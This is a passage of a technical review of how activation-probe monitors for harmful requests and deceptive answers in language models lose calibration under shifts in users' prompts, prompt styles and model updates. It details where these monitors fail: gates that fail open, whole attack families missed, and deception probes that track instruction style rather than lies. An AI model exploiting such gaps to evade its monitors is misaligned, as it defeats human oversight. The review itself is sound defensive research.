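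A probe trained using the usual pair of instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, did badly on MASK, a benchmark in which models are pressured to lie. Its AUROC on one part of MASK was 0.374, so lies tended to score lower than honest answers. Using a pair about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose that pair after seeing the test results, so 0.697 is the best their set of instructions could do, not a fair estimate of what a developer would get.

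Probes trained on part of each test dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the examples, and the usual probe failed because it had learned a different distinction. Some of the near-perfect probes may also have learned shortcuts, since their training and test examples came from the same source.

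A test can also create a shortcut by changing only one class. Luo and colleagues encoded the harmful prompts in base64 and two other codes but left the harmless ones as plain text, and their score reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple character-frequency statistic, computed without a language model, reached at least 0.997 on the same test. When they encoded the harmless prompts as well, the AUROC of their score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the earlier result had measured only whether a text was encoded. A test of whether a detector withstands a change of style or format has to make the change in both classes.

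### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often calibrate on public collections of tidy instructions, because these are easy to get and almost entirely harmless. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how this affects the FPR. They set thresholds for a 5% target FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to 500 harmless prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages from real users.

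One study tested five detectors on each of four open chat models. One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. Three others used hidden states or gradients, and the fifth used only perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. The linear probe's false positive rate (FPR) was between 12.4% and 19.8% on ToxicChat and between 15.2% and 25.6% on WildChat. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above the 5% target.

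The small calibration sample of 200 prompts can't explain the gap. Some deviation is normal at that size, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce an FPR above about 9% in only one case in 20, and most of their results were still above that limit after a correction for the number of comparisons. They also calibrated one detector on equally small samples of ToxicChat, which gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold did.

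Part of the gap may come from the training data. Of the linear probe's 800 harmless training examples, 300 came from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues kept those 300 out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts resemble them and scored lower than the real users' messages. Training data can't explain the whole gap, because the perplexity detector has no such training set and still flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of ToxicChat. The probe's results still suggest that a developer shouldn't calibrate on held-out prompts from a source that also supplied training data.

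Some of the "harmless" messages might have been attacks, which would make the FPR look too high. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of an attack changed the FPR little. But WildChat's labels are automatic, so a few correct alarms may still count as false ones.

The threshold also affects the reported detection rate. The next table gives the linear probe's results with thresholds from Dolly and from ToxicChat. Each detection rate is an average over twelve attack families.

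| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With thresholds set on ToxicChat, the FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was about 3% to 5%, and the probe caught far fewer attacks than with the Dolly threshold. The Dolly threshold's higher detection rates came with an FPR of 12% to 20% on real users' messages. A paper that measured the FPR on Dolly and the detection rate on attacks would report 95% detection at an FPR of about 5%, which this probe can't achieve on real traffic. With ToxicChat thresholds and a target FPR of 1%, the probe caught 19% to 42% of attacks.

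If harmless scores are normally distributed, as in the worked example, the ToxicChat figures correspond to an upward shift in those scores of 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. The same shift would raise the FPR from a target of 1% to roughly 3% to 6%. This is only an illustration, because Tehabsim and colleagues don't report how thresholds set on Dolly for a 1% target behave on user traffic.

Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but still imperfectly. The 18.7% false positive rate on AgentDojo, against a target of 10%, may be another example of imperfect transfer between similar datasets.

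### Changes among the attacks

The average over twelve families hides large differences between them. MTK, one of the detectors compared, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. On Llama-3, with a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 95.6% of one family and 0.2% of another, although its AUROC was above 0.9 for both.

The overall FNR therefore depends on how common each type of attack is. MTK would detect 86% of attacks if nine out of ten came from the family it catches and the rest from the one it misses, but 10% if the proportions were reversed. The harmless requests, the FPR and each attack's score would stay the same.

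The effect of a shift also depends on how many harmful scores lie near the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one attack family at a measured FPR of 5.4%, and all of it at an FPR of 7.6%. Nearly all of these attacks had scores in a narrow band just below the threshold. A slight rise in their scores would have cut the FNR from 89% to nearly zero, while a slight fall would have barely changed it. If a family's scores lay just above the threshold, a slight fall could make the gate miss the whole family.

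### A gate that fails open

In the Dolly comparison, real users' messages scored higher than the calibration prompts, so the gates failed closed. Luo and colleagues found the opposite with their own detector, which measures the model's attention to a fixed place in the prompt and passes the measurements to a set of decision trees. It isn't a linear probe, but the developer sets its threshold the same way.

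The gate was trained on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts with safety labels, and its threshold was set to give a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on 500 harmless prompts from the same source. On further BeaverTails prompts, the FPR was 1.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. On WildJailbreak, a separate collection, the FPR was 0.2%, and the gate caught only 3% of harmful prompts. It would have caught 25% with a threshold fitted to WildJailbreak.

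The last figure separates two sources of error. The misplaced threshold accounts for 22 percentage points of lost detection. Another 75% of harmful prompts would have passed even with a well-placed threshold, because their scores overlap with those of harmless prompts. A developer who looked only at false alarms would have seen an FPR one-fifth of the target, even though the detector was letting nearly all harmful prompts through.

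Luo and colleagues also tested a version of the score based on 20 of the model's attention heads, the components that decide how much each token draws on the others. This score ranked plainly worded requests well on JailbreakBench, a set of paired harmful and harmless requests, with an AUROC of 0.936. But the threshold set on BeaverTails for a 1% target was above every JailbreakBench score, so the gate flagged nothing. Calibrating on harmless prompts from JailbreakBench made the gate flag requests again.

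Luo and colleagues also tested whether the ranking, the probabilities and the threshold fail together. The table shows AUROC, ECE and the F1 score at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The last column gives the F1 score after they moved the threshold using some labeled examples from the new data.

| Data | AUROC | ECE | F1, threshold 0.5 | F1, threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (training source) | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
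| English to English translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

They conclude that a detector's threshold stops working before its ranking of inputs does. The F1 scores are weak evidence for this, because F1 depends on the base rate, which differs between the datasets. When they gave both classes equal weight, the best threshold for BeaverTails had an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, where the best possible threshold had 0.796, so a gate that weights both classes about equally would do nearly as well with the old threshold as with a new one. The failure at the 1% target is much stronger evidence. The two results are compatible because a threshold in the middle of the score range can work on new data even when one in the tail does not, and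 a gate that refuses requests needs a threshold in the tail.

The probabilities transferred less well. Platt scaling fitted on BeaverTails cut the ECE to 0.009 on BeaverTails and from 0.366 to 0.146 on WildJailbreak. On prompts translated out of English and back, the same correction raised the ECE from 0.041 to 0.171, although the detector ranked these prompts as well as those from the training source.

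All the classifiers had an AUROC near 0.98 on BeaverTails, but the linear ones did worse than the decision trees on the changed datasets. The average AUROC there was 0.75 for the decision trees, 0.64 for a linear support vector machine and 0.55 for logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear probe. These results came from attention patterns and may not carry over to hidden states, but they show that detectors that perform about equally well on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data.

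### Training on more varied text

If a probe fails because its training data were too uniform, more varied data should help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. Kumar instructed the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of answer using the activation at the last token. Kumar then had the models answer in eight other styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose, using each style for both honest and deceptive answers.

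| Model | AUROC, plain style | Average AUROC, eight other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

The probe on the largest model did no better than chance. Kumar argues that the probe had learned small differences in style caused by the two instructions. A request for pirate talk overrides those differences, and larger models follow the request more faithfully.

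Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The more varied training data restored most of the detection, with an average AUROC on the unseen styles of 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Sarcasm remained the hardest of these styles, at about 0.93 on both models.

Varied training explains only part of the rise in AUROC from 0.485 to 0.983 on the 27B model, because Kumar also switched from layer 27 to layer 34 for the second experiment. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already had an AUROC of 0.921 on the four unseen styles. Adding the extra styles to the training data raised this to 0.983, and raised the AUROC on the 4B model from 0.916 to 0.979. These gains are still useful, as they cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs by about three quarters. But most of the collapse on the 27B model seems to have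 depended on the layer, which weakens Kumar's conclusion that the training data was the only cause.

It is also unclear what the better probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the answers labeled deceptive, the model had told the truth despite being instructed to deceive. The original probe separated these answers from honest ones as well as it separated real lies, so it was detecting the instruction rather than the deception. The probe trained on varied styles may just detect that instruction more reliably. Kumar considers this the more likely explanation, though an intention to deceive could produce the same result.

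Kumar reports only AUROC for the changed styles, so a gate's error rates on them can't be determined from these results. The AUROC of 0.983 matches the worked example, where a shift of half a standard deviation more than tripled the FPR. To keep the FPR stable, varied training would have to keep the scores of harmless text in the same range across styles, which AUROC within each style doesn't measure.

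Probes did worse on new kinds of deception than on new styles. With the 27B model, a probe trained on the false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples from MASK, which means that in most pairs of one lie and one honest answer, it scored the honest answer as more deceptive. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because at almost any setting the probe would flag a larger share of honest answers than of lies.

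Adding examples of attacks that a detector misses can also make it worse at detecting others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored harmful examples with ones that resembled an attack family it had missed, and reset the threshold to a 5% target. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of the missed family. MTK compares prompts with stored examples, so a trained linear probe may react differently. A developer who broadens the training data still has to retest all the old cases as well as the new ones.

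### Distance between datasets

A developer would like to know in advance how badly a new dataset will affect a gate, preferably without labeling anything. One idea is to measure how different the new data are. McKenzie and colleagues did this for their six outside datasets, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between word frequencies:

$$D = \sum_i P_{\text{new}}(i)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(i)}{P_{\text{train}}(i)}$$

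Here $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$. The divergence is zero if each token is equally frequent in both datasets, and it grows as their vocabularies differ more.

Divergence was a poor guide to performance. The nearest dataset, with a divergence of 0.82, was Aya Redteaming, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A set of conversations from Anthropic had a divergence of 1.77, yet the probe's AUROC was higher on it (0.95) than on Aya (0.90). Medical reports and the mental health posts were almost equally distant, at 1.76 and 1.81. The medical reports were the only set on which the probes caught a good share of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, while the mental health posts gave some of the worst results.

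Six datasets are too few to rule out a weak relationship. Some of the errors on Aya may also be errors in its labels, since two human reviewers agreed on whether a case was high-stakes for only 58% of the Aya examples they checked, compared with 80% of the Anthropic conversations. *Confidently Wrong*, a study of detectors that read text, also found that the measured distance between datasets did not predict how much the detectors' performance fell.

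There are good reasons to expect this. If the average activation of harmless requests moves by a vector $\Delta$, the average score of a linear probe moves by

$$w \cdot \Delta = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the shift and the probe's weights. A very large shift at right angles to $w$ leaves the average score unchanged, and a small one along $w$ can ruin the threshold. Distances between texts, or between activations, measure the size of the shift and ignore the angle.

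Measuring the distance between scores avoids this problem, but a divergence doesn't show the direction of a shift, and it includes differences in the middle of the distribution that have no effect at the threshold. In the worked example, the KL divergence between new and old harmless scores is 0.125 whether the scores rise or fall by 0.5, but the FPR is 3.4% if they rise and 0.2% if they fall. When the harmless scores spread out, the divergence is only 0.083, yet the FPR is 3.7%, the highest of the three.

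Luo and colleagues use a distance that does give a guarantee. Let $F(t)$ be the share of harmless scores at or below $t$. The FPR is $1-F(t)$, so it can't change by more than the largest gap between the old and new versions of $F$:

$$\lvert \text{FPR}_{\text{new}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{old}} \rvert \;\le\; \max_t\, \lvert F_{\text{new}}(t) - F_{\text{old}}(t) \rvert$$

For an upward shift of 0.5 in the worked example, the largest gap is 19.7 percentage points, so the bound allows an FPR of up to 20.7%, but the actual FPR is 3.4%. The bound is loose because it uses the largest gap, which is at a score of 0.25, where many harmless scores lie. The gap at the threshold of 2.326 is only 2.4 points. To use that gap instead, a developer would need the scores of new requests known to be harmless, and could calculate the new FPR directly from those scores.

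## What a change in the model does to a fixed probe and threshold

A gate's error rates can change even if users keep sending the same requests. The developer may fine-tune the language model, replace it with a new release, or compress it to make it cheaper to run. The Equifax question then produces different activations, but the probe still applies weights fitted to the old activations, and the gate still uses the threshold the developer set on the old scores.

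Suppose an update turns a prompt's activation $h$ into $h + \delta$, where $\delta$ differs from prompt to prompt. The score of a linear probe with weights $w$ then changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The average score rises if $w \cdot \delta$ is positive on average, and the scores spread out if high scores rise and low scores fall. Like a change in the inputs, either effect can push harmless prompts over the threshold without changing AUROC, provided that harmful and harmless scores shift or spread in the same way.

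Here too, a large movement at right angles to $w$ has little effect on the score. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to continue text, and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on a stronger model's output. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming words and unsafe prompts that resemble them.

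A rotation of this size should reduce the probe's performance only slightly. If both classes are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, a probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them after a rotation of $\theta$, which is 87% at 30°. In the worked example with normal scores, that would lower AUROC from 0.983 to 0.967. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, slightly more than predicted from the angles.

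The false alarm rate changed more. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models, although their AUROC on that test changed by at most 0.042. Tsatsos used the default threshold of zero, which isn't set to give a particular FPR, so these figures are evidence that the scores moved, but they don't measure how far a calibrated gate's FPR would be from its target.

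### Quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how well probes keep their ranking through routine changes to a model. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes requests, detecting personal information, and telling the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones. Each probe read the activation of the prompt's last token at one of six layers.

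Duan then changed the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, which leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones. There was one each for general instruction following, safe behavior, and removing personal information. Three more merged these additional weights into the model, and the last, QLoRA, trained the safety version on top of a 4-bit model.

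Duan kept the probes fixed and compared their AUROC on the same test prompts before and after each change to the model. All the probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.75. A probe is stale if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, which Duan counted as a big drop, or is below 0.70 after the change, which Duan counted as an operational failure.

| Change | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Big drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
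|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation hardly affected the ranking, but fine-tuning often damaged it. This may be because, as Duan suggests, quantisation methods are designed to preserve a model's outputs, while fine-tuning is designed to change them.

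Many of these comparisons overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. Merging LoRA weights barely changes the model's arithmetic, so the merged results repeat the LoRA results almost exactly. Each setting also appears five times, with probes trained on overlapping samples of the same data. The fine-tuning results come from only eight sets of trained weights, four per model. Still, the gap between 2% and 43% is too wide for this to matter much, and it remained when Duan moved the cutoff for a big drop anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07. The ranking of QLoRA as the worst change is less certain because Duan tested QLoRA only with the safety data, whereas the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training.

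The effect also varied by task. Fine-tuning and quantisation together caused a big drop in 57% of comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for XSTest. The personal information figure may be partly due to fine-tunes that taught the model to handle such information differently, since they changed what the probe was meant to detect.

The change in AUROC was a poor guide to the loss of detection at low FPRs. For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at an FPR of 1% fell by 11.7 percentage points. For personal information, AUROC fell by 0.089 and detection by 6.7 points. These detection rates are noisy because each test set contained at most about 150 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to only one or two prompts.

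The changed models' activations still contained the information needed for detection, but the old probes' directions no longer fit them. In 42 comparisons, Duan trained a new probe on the changed model's activations, and it regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

### Sixteen public updates at a 1% threshold

Duan did not report the FPR when a developer keeps the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured it for 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the older model with 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, chose the layer where the probe best ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, and set a threshold for an FPR of 1%. They then ran the same test prompts through the newer model without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested two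 of the updates on two datasets each, for a total of 18 combinations of update and dataset.

A threshold set from a finite sample is noisy, so Shire and Kim randomly split the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. For each split, they computed the ratio of the FPR after the update to the FPR before it. They count a cell as damaged if the average ratio is at least 2 (the gate fails closed) or at most 0.5 (the gate fails open).

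The first phase covered seven updates. In six, the developer turned a base model into a chat model ("instruct" in the table), and the seventh was a new version of a base model. The prompts came from two sets of labeled requests, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

| First phase | FPR ratio | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to instruct, Aegis | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
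| Mistral-7B v0.1 to instruct, WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% | 89.4% | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B to instruct, Aegis | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to instruct, Aegis | 2.4 | 42.0% | 54.1% | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to instruct, WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% | 79.8% | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to instruct, Aegis | 2.2 | 41.1% | 53.5% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to instruct, Aegis | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
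| OLMo-2-7B to instruct, Aegis | 3.1 | 38.0% | 57.0% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, Aegis | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |

The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine cells. The largest rise was for Mistral on Aegis, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 divisions, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01. In the million-request example, the gate would raise about 151,000 false alarms after this update instead of 10,000.

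The second phase covered nine updates, all tested on WildGuardMix. Four were new releases of chat models, and the other five were single steps in turning a base model into a chat model, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or training on human preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Second phase | FPR ratio | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
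| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.1 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
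| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | 1.1 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 0.8 | 82.5% | 77.8% | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | 0.987 | 0.987 |

Here the FPR at least doubled in two cells and fell by more than half in one. The most worrying of the 18 results is the Mistral gate that failed open. Its detection rate fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while false alarms almost disappeared. In all ten cells that failed closed, detection rose along with the FPR.

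Some of these classifications are borderline. In four of the ten cells that failed closed, the range of ratios over the 1,000 divisions includes values below 2. Shire and Kim also set the cutoffs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first results. The Mistral, Gemma and OLMo results are far enough from the cutoffs that neither problem affects them. Hardware differences are unlikely to explain the results, because running one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor gave ratios between 0.9995 and 1.003.

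The results aren't limited to linear probes. When Shire and Kim repeated the first phase with a small neural network as the probe, the false positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine cells.

Even in an undamaged cell, the gate's behavior can change a lot for some users. When Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the overall FPR rose by only 17%, but the gate flagged the safe prompts in XSTest more than twice as often. These prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous, like the Equifax question. After the first Mistral update, the gate at a middle layer flagged 48% of them, up from 5.3%.

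At a target FPR of 5% instead of 1%, only six of the 18 cells counted as damaged. This agrees with the Gaussian example, in which the same shift multiplied the FPR by less at looser targets. But five cells had only dropped from just above the cutoff to just below it, so the lower count doesn't mean a loose target is safe. Shire and Kim also compared the error after each update with the ordinary sampling error of the threshold. By that test, they found damage in six of seven updates on Aegis at the 5% target, but in only two at 1%, where the sampling error is larger. The difference in sampling error explains only part of this gap, and they don't explain the rest.

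### Why the two phases can't be compared

Eight of nine cells were damaged in the first phase, which went from a base model to a chat model, and three of nine in the second, which updated a chat model. Shire and Kim warn against concluding that gates survive the second kind of change better, because the phases differed in several ways at once.

Every update in the first phase started from a base model, and both the base and updated models received the prompt without a chat template. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template, which adds markers and sometimes a system message. In the second phase, the chat models received their templates, and the probe averaged activations over the user's message only. Shire and Kim selected the second set of updates by a rule they had fixed before computing any test scores, but no written rule for the first set survives.

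Both updates that failed closed in the second phase also changed the text the model received. Llama-3.1's template adds a default system message that Llama-3's lacks, and OLMo-2's base model received plain text while its successor received text formatted with a template. The rise in the FPR could come from the new weights, the new text or both. The Mistral update that failed open kept the same text but changed two settings for how the model handles positions in long inputs.

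The probe's design can change the direction of the failure. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the template, none of the nine cells failed closed and three failed open. The ratio fell from 2.3 to 0.495 for the Llama update and from 1.0 to 0.24 for the Qwen update. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer and training settings for these probes, so the reading position may not be the only cause.

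Shire and Kim cite more direct evidence from *The Base Case*, an anonymous conference submission then under review. It followed probes through the training stages of two other models and found that updating a chat model changed the threshold's FPR less than updating a base model did.

### Two numbers that explain most of the change

If an update mainly shifts and stretches the scores, the new FPR should follow from the old scores and two properties of the new ones, their mean and their standard deviation. Shire and Kim call this the two-moment model. For each harmless prompt $x$ with an old score $s(x)$, it gives a modelled new score

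$$\tilde{s}(x) = \mu_1 + \bigl(s(x) - \mu_0\bigr)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities after it. The modelled FPR is the share of these new scores at or above the threshold $T$. Because the formula moves the actual old scores, it keeps the shape of their distribution and doesn't assume that they are normal.

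The same calculation shows what the update has done to the threshold. A prompt passes $T$ after the update if its old score was at least

$$T' = \mu_0 + (T - \mu_1)\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

In the worked example, a threshold of 2.326 gives an FPR of 1%. Suppose an update raises the mean of the harmless scores from 0 to 0.3 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. Then $T'$ is 1.688, so the update has the same effect on false alarms as lowering the threshold to 1.688, and the FPR rises to 4.6%. The change in the mean alone would have raised it to 2.1%.

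Shire and Kim counted how often the modelled ratio of new to old FPR came within a factor of 1.5 of the real one. For the second phase, they recorded their predictions before computing any test scores and tested each of the nine updates at seven layers, for a total of 63 cells. The table also shows a simpler model that uses only the change in the mean. A cell "moved" if its real FPR changed by more than a factor of 1.5.

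| Cells | Number | Mean and standard deviation | Mean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, cells that moved | 120 | 85.8% | 26.7% |
| Second phase, all cells | 63 | 90.5% | 73.0% |
| Second phase, cells that moved | 22 | 77.3% | 40.9% |

The 90.5% overstates how well the model predicts changes in FPR. The FPR hardly moved in 41 of the 63 cells, so always predicting no change would have been right 65% of the time. The other 22 cells are a harder test, and the model was right in 17 of them (77.3%). Predicting no change would have been wrong in all 22, and the mean alone was right in only nine, so the change in spread matters. However, 22 is a small number, and Shire and Kim picked out those cells after seeing the results.

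The model can explain a change in FPR only after the fact, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it gives. A check that a developer can run on stored prompts uses the same idea. The model was less accurate when Shire and Kim added artificial shifts to the scores, coming within a factor of 1.5 in only 66% of cells. Every miss involved a downward shift, which may be because a low FPR depends on very few prompts. In the Mistral cell that failed open, a ratio of 0.055 leaves about three flagged prompts among 6,000 harmless ones. Shire and Kim instead attributed the misses to an unusually heavy upper tail in the scores, but their own test did not support this.

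### Safety training moves harmless scores more

Publicly released models differ in too many ways to show which kind of training moves the scores. Shire and Kim therefore used LoRA to fine-tune one base model, Mistral-7B v0.1, on three datasets: Alpaca, which consists of general instructions, and HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain examples meant to make a model safer. They trained on each dataset for 25, 100 and 400 steps and applied the old probes and thresholds.

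After 25 training steps, the FPR missed its 1% target by a factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca, 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 14 with HH-harmless, as a geometric average over the layers. After 100 steps, the factors were about 1.4, 5 and 7. At the worst layer, the FPR was 21 times its target after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF. On a logarithmic scale, the two safety datasets caused five to seven times as much error as Alpaca at every length of training.

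The size and direction of the activations' movement both affected the average score, but direction mattered much more. At layer 12, after 25 steps, PKU-SafeRLHF had moved the average harmless activation 1.8 times as far as Alpaca had. The cosine of the angle between the movement and the probe's weights was 0.041 for PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.001 for Alpaca. The effect on the average score is the distance moved times this cosine, so it was more than 50 times as large for PKU-SafeRLHF. Even for PKU-SafeRLHF, the movement was at about 88° to the probe's weights, so nearly all of it had no effect on the score.

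The safety datasets moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Safety training may make a model represent more prompts as potentially dangerous, and the probe may detect this change. Shire and Kim offer the general idea only as an interpretation. This explanation would fit the first phase, where every update to a chat model raised the FPR. But the FPR also tripled between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which is a chat model, so safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

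I put more weight on the PKU-SafeRLHF result than on the HH-harmless one because some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the test set, including about 8% of the harmless Aegis prompts by 400 steps. The PKU-SafeRLHF data had no exact matches. Both results come from a single base model and one training run per dataset, so the variation between runs is unknown. The error was largest after 25 steps for all three datasets, so even a very short fine-tune can ruin a threshold. This contradicts Shire and Kim's prediction that longer training would cause more damage.

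### Ranking and the rate at a threshold

None of the 18 cells contains a stale probe under Duan's criteria. Every probe started with an AUROC above 0.75, lost less than 0.05, and ended at 0.70 or higher. Under Shire and Kim's criterion, 11 of the 18 cells are damaged. After the first Mistral update, AUROC fell by only 0.0058, well within Duan's limits, but false alarms rose fifteenfold, far more than Shire and Kim's criterion allows.

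Both conclusions are correct, because Duan measures ranking, and Shire and Kim measure the FPR at a fixed threshold. The two-moment model's success suggests that most of these updates shifted or stretched all the scores in roughly the same way, which preserves their ranking. When Shire and Kim retrained the probe on the newer model, the median gain in AUROC was only 0.002, so the old probes had lost little of their ability to rank.

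Shire and Kim's criterion counts only false alarms, so an update that lowered the scores of attacks and left those of harmless prompts unchanged would not count as damage. The Tulu-3 update from SFT to DPO is a mild example. Detection fell by almost five percentage points, partly because all scores fell, but the criterion does not count this as damage.

The choice of measure doesn't explain why LoRA fine-tuning lowered AUROC by a median of 0.037 in Duan's tests but by only about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also found that ordinary probes lose ranking ability after updates, with average falls under LoRA of 5.1 to 9.7 percentage points according to Shire and Kim. The probes that Bakker and Louizos propose lose less. These probes represent each prompt by the angles between its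 activation and those of a fixed set of example prompts, and the angles stay the same if an update rotates all activations together.

These experiments differ in their models, data, tasks and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim say they can't tell which of these differences matters. The token positions that the probe reads may be part of the explanation. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim usually averaged over many tokens. When they read only the last position in the second phase, the largest fall in AUROC grew from 0.004 to 0.048, close to Duan's cutoff.

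Duan's finding that quantisation is mostly harmless also concerns only ranking, so it doesn't rule out a change in the FPR at a fixed threshold. Pruning is another form of compression, which removes some of a model's weights. Shire and Kim cite a second anonymous submission, in which a probe for harmful requests flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after two out of every four weights were pruned.

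## Detecting that error rates have moved and resetting the threshold

After updating the language model, a developer can run the stored calibration prompts through the new version and see how their scores have changed. This requires no new labels. The check can't detect a change in the users alone, because an unchanged model and probe give each stored prompt the same score. The FPR on the stored prompts stays at its target, however far the rate on live traffic has moved. Detecting such a change requires recent traffic, and measuring its effect on the error rates usually requires labels for some of that traffic.

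### Checks on stored prompts after a model update

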